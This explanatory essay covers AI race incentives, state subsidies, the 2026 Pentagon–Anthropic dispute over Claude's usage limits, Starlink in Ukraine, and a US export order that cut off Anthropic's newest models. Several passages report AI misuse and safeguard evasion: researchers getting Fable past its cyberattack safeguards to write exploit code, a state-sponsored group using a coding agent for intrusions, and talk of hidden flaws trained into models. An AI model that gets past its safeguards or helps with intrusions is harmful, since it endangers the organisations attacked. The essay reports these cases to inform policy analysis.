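To stay in front, the leader limits its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (*d* ÷ *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster would be 20%.

State funding can raise or lower the danger. If two states raise their teams' capabilities equally, the lead stays the same and so does the danger. Funding the second-place team shrinks the lead and makes the leader less careful, while funding the leader does the opposite. Funding new national developers adds teams, which also tends to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster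 is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Enmity may also grow when teams come to represent rival states rather than companies.

A state could also pay for safety directly. If public money halved the speed a team loses by being careful, the second team would have to cut its safety twice as far to catch up. The leader in the first example could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without being overtaken.

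People seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players were not running companies or governments, so the experiment supports this general tendency but not any forecast about AI.

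The 2013 model does not include time, so it cannot show what happens when subsidies make AI arrive sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of development. Three companies divide their compute between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the extra danger it creates. Gan assumes that racing companies would pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if one rule set the same research share for all three, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

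The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages. Making every company spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6% if the companies remain free to race. A company that slows down by itself doesn't reduce the risk much either, because its rivals slow only part of the way in response. A country that restrained only its own companies would have a similar problem.

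### Could international rules restrain the race?

WTO rules already prohibit subsidies that depend on the recipient exporting or using local inputs instead of imported ones. Most other subsidies to particular companies or industries are "actionable", which means another member can respond if they harm its industry.

Much of the public money for AI falls outside these rules or near their limits. The subsidy agreement covers goods, and the WTO has no comparable rules for services such as online access to a model. A government that buys shares on terms a private investor would accept is not giving a subsidy, so Washington could argue that it did not subsidize Intel when it bought the company's shares below the market price. Governments can also claim an exception for national security, which is now one of their main reasons for supporting AI.

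The rules also take a long time to enforce. In their 2024 paper, Evenett and colleagues recall the dispute over Airbus and Boeing. The WTO eventually allowed the United States to impose $7.5 billion a year in countermeasures over European support for Airbus, and allowed the EU to impose $4 billion over American support for Boeing. The two sides later agreed to scale back their subsidies, but that truce came in 2021, 17 years after the United States brought its case, which is too slow for AI. The WTO has also become weaker. Its appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing.

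A new treaty would need a way to detect cheating. Suppose the two states in the first table agree not to subsidise, and each promises to resume permanently if it sees the other subsidising. A state that cheats gains 5 in the first year and then loses 10 every year after that. Cheating is unattractive as long as the state values next year's money at more than a third of this year's. If the cheating stays hidden for two years, that threshold rises to about 58%. The threat also would not deter a state that believes one year's advantage in AI would last permanently.

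Subsidies for AI are easy to hide, especially when the money passes through several layers of funds, as it often does in China. Governments also disagree about what counts as a subsidy. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, says that from 2005 to 2024 Chinese companies received about three to eight times as much in subsidies as competitors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When the OECD published a report with a similar message in 2026, China's commerce ministry called it "one-sided and arbitrary" and said that its definition of subsidies departed from the WTO consensus, as Alice Li reported in the South China Morning Post.

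States can control one another's subsidies when they share an authority that can enforce the rules, as European Union members do. Members normally need the European Commission's approval before they give large sums to companies, and the Commission can order a company to repay illegal aid. However, the EU relaxed these rules during the pandemic and the energy crisis, and Martín Espejo notes that it kept some of the changes afterward. The United States and China have no common authority that could play the Commission's role.

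A total ban would also be the wrong aim if a domestic supplier is worth more to each state than the subsidy costs. Both states could still gain from a cap on subsidies. If 6 were enough to secure the supplier, and each state spent 10 only to keep up with the other, a cap of 6 would save each of them 4 without making either less secure.

An agreement on safety or speed would address the danger in the Armstrong and Gan models more directly, and it could leave subsidies alone. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

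Checking compliance with such an agreement could create a risk. In the 2013 model, teams become less careful as they learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to neglect safety. Inspectors would therefore do better to report whether each company is keeping to the limit, without revealing how capable its models are.

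## What happens when a military depends on a private AI company?

A military that relies on one AI company may have to accept the company's terms, because losing the service in the middle of a war would be worse. The company also takes a risk, because its customer is a state with legal power over its suppliers, which can demand new terms after the company has spent years preparing to serve it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute of this kind over limits on military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

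### How hold-up works

Hold-up can occur only when the contract doesn't cover every situation and at least one side would find it expensive to leave. Economists such as Oliver Williamson and Benjamin Klein developed the idea in the 1970s to explain dealings with industrial suppliers, but it also applies well to AI. A radar has one function, which a contract can describe, whereas a general-purpose model can summarise intercepted messages, write code or suggest targets, and each new version can do things that neither side anticipated when they signed.

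Changing supplier is expensive because the military has to vet the new company, test its model, rebuild the software around it and retrain staff. Suppose an AI service is worth $50 million a month to a military, over and above its price, and would take six months and $100 million to replace. If the supplier left at once, the military would lose

6 × $50 million + $100 million = $400 million.

The military would therefore make concessions worth up to $400 million to keep the service. It could pay a higher price or accept a limit on how it uses the model.

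The military would probably concede less than the maximum, because the supplier would lose money too. Say a break would cost the supplier $120 million in profit. If the two sides share the benefit of staying together equally, the military concedes $140 million, which leaves each of them $260 million better off than after a break. The balance changes if the military has somewhere else to go:

| Situation | Military's loss from a break | Outcome of an equal split |
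| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier can leave at once, and nobody is ready to replace it | $400 million | The military concedes $140 million |
| The supplier has to keep serving during the six-month change | $100 million | The supplier concedes $10 million |
| A second supplier can take over in one month for $20 million | $70 million | The supplier concedes $25 million |

In this example, having a second supplier ready reduces the military's loss from a sudden break with the first. It also means that the first supplier, rather than the military, has to offer better terms to keep the contract. If keeping the second supplier ready costs $60 million a year and reduces the loss from a break by $330 million, it would pay for itself through smaller losses alone when the yearly chance of a break is above about 18%. Better terms from the first supplier would lower that threshold.

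The state can hold up the supplier in the same way. Suppose a company spends $60 million on a version of its model for classified networks and can't sell that version to anyone else. Once it has spent the money, it is better off accepting any price above its running costs than losing the customer. The state can then push for terms that never let the company recover the $60 million.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

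The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and both sides mostly accept the facts it sets out. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of four it signed with AI companies that summer.

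The four agreements had the same ceiling, but press reports in early 2026 described Claude as the only frontier model then working on the Pentagon's classified networks, which it reached through the software company Palantir. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret clearance for its facilities. If a replacement in the example above had to start that process from the beginning, the military would lose $1 billion instead of $400 million.

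The size of the contract was therefore a poor measure of the Pentagon's dependence. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $8 million a month, a trivial sum for the department.

Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the military. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited two uses: the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

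These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for the requests it received, but Anthropic could not read them, and the system that produced them could not block anything.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

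Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written for, so a rule allowing anything lawful would not protect Americans enough.

The American military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3 made the talks more difficult. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said that Anthropic had expressed unease to Palantir about how the military used Claude in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon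 that the company had no objection to that use. The record doesn't show what an Anthropic executive had asked, or whether the question was moral, legal or technical.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

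The two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. They are still consistent as bargaining tactics, because both give the company more to lose by refusing.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic was holding up the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to change limits that had been in Anthropic's terms from the start, and Anthropic was keeping them. The Pentagon can fairly reply that GenAI.mil was a new deployment and that a buyer may set new terms for new work.

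The Pentagon's main leverage, however, came from outside the contract, because a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can threaten a supplier's business with everyone else. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures Hegseth and Trump later announced would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's $200 million ceiling.

### The designation and the removal order

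On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic itself, he said, would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

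The phase-out moved the Pentagon from the first row of the table above to the second. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out.

Civilian agencies acted much faster. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A chatbot on office computers seems far easier to give up than a model built into classified systems, although some agencies may have gone without a replacement.

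Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by about the start of September. (Bot Mutiny dates the order to March 6.)

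*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and each sent Anthropic to a different court:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A defence law enacted in 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
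| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Court | A federal trial court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
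| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on September 25, 2026 |

The first interim rulings also differed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under the first law, Trump's order, and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. On April 8 the Washington appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict when the opposing harm was one company's financial loss. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Anthropic under the second law, despite the California ruling.

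In the California ruling, Lin found that the record behind the designation was thin. It rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle.

By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the central claim. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model does not change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using it.

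Lin concluded that Section 3252 describes covert sabotage by an adversary, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had acted without giving it a chance to respond, and had not explained why milder measures would fail. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

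Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. It remained free to choose another AI supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The Venezuela episode had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

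The majority read the terms "any person" and "manipulate" in the 2018 law in their ordinary sense. Under that reading, a supplier that shapes its model so that it will not do certain things is manipulating the product, even if its motives are good, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic may have no way to switch off a model already in use, but said the risk remained because Anthropic trains every new version and the Pentagon can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

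In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, the law covers deliberate subversion by deception, not a contractor's honest enforcement of terms that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat itself.

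Henderson's reading seems more natural for a list that begins with sabotage, but the majority's is not absurd. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and the difference should mean something. But it may mean only that the newer law also covers saboteurs who do not work for an enemy.

### Where the rulings really conflict

The courts could disagree about the two designations because the laws define risk differently. They cannot both be right about why the Pentagon acted.

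The D.C. Circuit majority concluded from the order of events that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing the "all lawful uses" term, not for its opinions. According to the majority's reasoning, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and during 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon tolerated this and gave the company a contract. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the term.

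Lin looked at the same weeks but noticed that Anthropic's limits had already been in place for two years. Officials had praised the company and given it security clearances during that time, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement.

The timing cannot show which was the cause, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it points to both causes. It said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

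When the government has mixed motives, much depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial factor and then required the government to show that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 2026 ruling in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That ruling required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for speed. The D.C. Circuit majority found such a need in Anthropic's case. It added that any error was harmless, because the department sent its evidence on March 19, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it on June 3.

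### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by mid-November.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the 2 to 1 split and the conflict over Anthropic's free-speech claim also make a rehearing more plausible.

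Until then, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott remain blocked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government has pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. A fast-growing company could lose that much business and still increase its revenue, and the spring figures date from after Lin had blocked most of the measures.

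### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The first argument for the Pentagon is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide what the military may do, rather than an unelected company such as Anthropic. If every supplier added its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to work out in the middle of an operation which rules applied to which tool. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, and a disagreement about what they cover could arise at a critical moment.

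Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Michael gave an example from a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. No military would want to depend on such a call during a missile attack.

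The main argument for Anthropic is that refusing to sell something is different from sabotaging it. A product's maker often knows best where it fails, and the state is better off if the maker can say so without fear. If a company is labeled a security risk for setting honest limits, other companies will hide their doubts or stay out of military work. Anthropic's limits were also narrow, and the Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

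That last point supports Anthropic's case less than it seems to. If the Pentagon never meant to do these things, the limits would hardly have restricted it, but the Pentagon could equally ask why the company needed them. The underlying disagreement was about who would decide future cases that neither side could foresee.

The Pentagon can refuse to buy a model with limits it dislikes, and both courts accept that. The designation is harder to justify because it does more than end the Pentagon's own business with Anthropic. The best defence is that contractors had built Claude into their products, so cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably want a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. But Michael did not give this reason in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement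 rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

The designation also doesn't fit the danger very well. The government conceded that any AI company could train a hidden flaw or an unexpected refusal into its next model. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have removed that danger from Claude, since a contract does not change how a model behaves. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling makes ordinary licensing terms a potential security risk for any technology supplier. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in a narrow reading of the law, but the majority's reasoning does seem to cover ordinary licensing terms.

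### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

On February 27, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the military's classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements covering classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

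Each model still needs testing and integration before it can serve as a replacement, but the Pentagon had become much less dependent on one company. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the speed of these deals suggests he wasn't just bluffing.

OpenAI's terms were closer to Anthropic's than the quarrel suggests. The published part of OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added language against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

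Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits differ mainly in who can change them. Anthropic wanted two fixed prohibitions, while the limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract refers to existing law and policy. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, that limit would loosen too.

OpenAI also said that it would run its models in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the safety software as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If the software works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI has more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not see or alter once it was installed. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's test, which is based on what a supplier does, OpenAI could also be a supply chain risk. The Pentagon has treated the two companies differently because only OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's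 principle.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave government partners access to it. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Having several suppliers protects a military against losing an ordinary service, but much less against losing a capability that only one company has.

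### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows what can happen when a military has few alternatives to a private company. Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink for communication soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the waters near Crimea so that naval drones could attack Russian ships. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

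SpaceX also told the Pentagon in September 2022 that it could not keep paying for much of the Starlink service in Ukraine. Musk publicly backed down in October, but in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for the service.

| | Starlink in Ukraine | Claude at the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's control during an operation | It decides where the network works | None over an installed model |
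| Substitutes | No close equivalent | Several within months |
| User's legal power over the supplier | Almost none | Very large |
| Outcome | Ukraine worked within SpaceX's limits | The Pentagon excluded the supplier |

These two cases show that the dangers on each side are real. In Ukraine, a private supplier's judgement prevented a planned military operation, and in the United States, the government responded to limits a supplier set by threatening the supplier's wider business. The cases don't show how often such things happen, because both became famous when the relationship went wrong, and quietly renegotiated contracts rarely make the news.

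The Pentagon and Ukraine cases cannot show which difference decided the outcome, because control, substitutes and legal power all favoured the Pentagon and worked against Ukraine. The hold-up example suggests that substitutes matter most when the two sides bargain over a contract. The Pentagon's threats show that legal power can matter just as much, because a government without a good substitute for Claude could still have tried to compel Anthropic to supply it.

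## What happens when a country depends on another country's AI companies?

A country that relies on foreign AI services can lose them within hours if the supplier's government orders a cut-off, even when the two countries are allies. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, and one of them stayed off for almost three weeks. A country without frontier AI companies can limit the damage from a cut-off, but each way of doing so leaves it dependent on someone else, usually American chipmakers or Chinese developers.

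### How a state can use a network against others

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of this kind of power. In global networks for money and information, a few hubs tend to be far better connected than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic to learn what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting such a position to gain a bargaining advantage.

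Earlier scholars, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, were more optimistic. They expected countries to depend on each other and the imbalances in that dependence to shrink over time, which would make it unattractive for one country to cut another off.

To use a hub on its territory against other countries, a state needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to the company running the hub. In 2019, Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies had these for financial messaging, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. As long as these governments agreed, they could both monitor the system and cut other countries off from it. For the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them exclude other countries.

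AI services fit part of this theory well. The United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%, according to figures from Germany's ifo Institute in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). But as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them, rather than a network.

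Banks need a messaging system that other banks use, so a new rival is almost useless until many have joined. A language model is about as useful to one ministry whether or not other ministries use it, so each can change supplier by itself. This weakens American leverage, which depends mostly on American models being better. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that this leverage will last only while American models stay far ahead and allies find the terms credible.

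The panopticon effect is possible too, because foreign users send their questions and documents to the supplier. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and American investigators can seek a court order for data that a company holds. Washington used the chokepoint in the June case, and nothing in that case suggests that it used the models to spy on allies.

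### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It immediately required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order.

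The order depended on users' citizenship and immigration status rather than their location, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. A French engineer in California counted as foreign unless she had permanent residence. Online services don't normally know their users' immigration status, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. Businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic whichever platform delivered the model. Anthropic's older models kept working.

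On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. Anthropic then restored Mythos to some American organisations that run critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

The government kept some influence even after Mythos no longer needed a licence. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI did this without any published export order.

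### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce had apparently never used before, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.

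The second ground, the risk that Chinese military intelligence might use Fable, doesn't by itself explain why the rule should apply worldwide and require even a hospital in Canada to get a licence.

It is also doubtful that using a model from abroad counts as an export. When someone in Paris sends Claude a question, only the answer crosses the border. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the supplier's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

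For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a user sees neither the model's weights nor its source code. The government could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. But the export rules don't treat sharing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

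Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible and suggests another argument for it, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled cyberweapon. This argument could support limits on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named entire models.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the order had already had its effect before a court was likely to rule. This matters for Farrell and Newman's theory because a government may not need clear legal authority to close a chokepoint for a few weeks if the company it orders to do so won't risk criminal penalties to test the law.

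### Was the order justified?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the workaround could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described the finding as minor. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including one from OpenAI and a Chinese open-weight model, so others could check. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

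The general case for controls is stronger than the case for this order. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* attributes the American controls partly to fear of similar attacks on US infrastructure. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, even a short delay gives defenders time to fix them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that Washington used a blunt measure because it had no proportionate one.

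Nationality was a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. The Chinese group had used ordinary commercial accounts, and an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique too. The order also took the models away from security teams in allied countries and, as a side effect, in the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift it.

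Controls can also drive customers away. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers will switch to foreign products, even worse ones, and that other countries will develop alternatives. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* describes European and Asian customers as already looking elsewhere. That is plausible, but an outage of less than three weeks is too short to show much. Large organisations change suppliers slowly, so any loss would appear mainly in later contracts.

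Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free programs, and the government dropped most of the rules by 2000. They accept that controls on AI models may fail in the same way, but argue that they would fail slowly, and a country locked out for a year in the meantime would still suffer. Frontier models are also harder to reproduce than encryption, which doesn't need a giant data centre.

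### How allied governments reacted

The order dominated the AI talks at the G7 summit in Evian, France, the following week. According to Newsday (2026), President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that if Washington could switch the models off overnight, "we won't buy any models made by these companies". The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington refused.

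Most allies wanted better access rather than a break with American suppliers. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington. Participants at the G7 summit discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the most advanced models.

France came closest to changing its spending because of the case. On June 16, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced an additional €655 million of public investment in AI. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) quotes him as saying that France should not depend on partners capable of "cutting off access". *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (Albertini, 2026), a question in the National Assembly, asked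 how France would respond to the American decision. The finance minister, Roland Lescure, cited the new money in his reply.

But Lescure also said the investment was in line with earlier plans. The money comes through France 2030, an existing programme, and Lecornu announced it the day before VivaTech, a large annual technology fair in Paris. Four days is also very little time to design a package of that size. The order may have increased the sum or hurried the announcement, but the public statements don't show by how much.

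Other announcements from the same month are weaker evidence. Reuters' *France mobilises €13 billion for tech sovereignty funding push* (2026) covers money from institutional investors under a scheme that has raised funds since 2020, and the European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package before the American order.

Lecornu announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would drop the American software company Palantir, and Lescure named a French firm, ChapsVision, as the replacement. Both men linked the change to the need for independence, though an agency would normally take months to arrange it.

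Some commentators think Europeans misread the order. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in the commentary *The Anthropic episode* that it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support this, since Washington asked its allies for nothing in return for restoring Fable. The episode therefore does not meet Drezner's definition, which requires a bargaining advantage. It could still give Washington such an advantage later, because a government that has lost access once will take the next threat more seriously.

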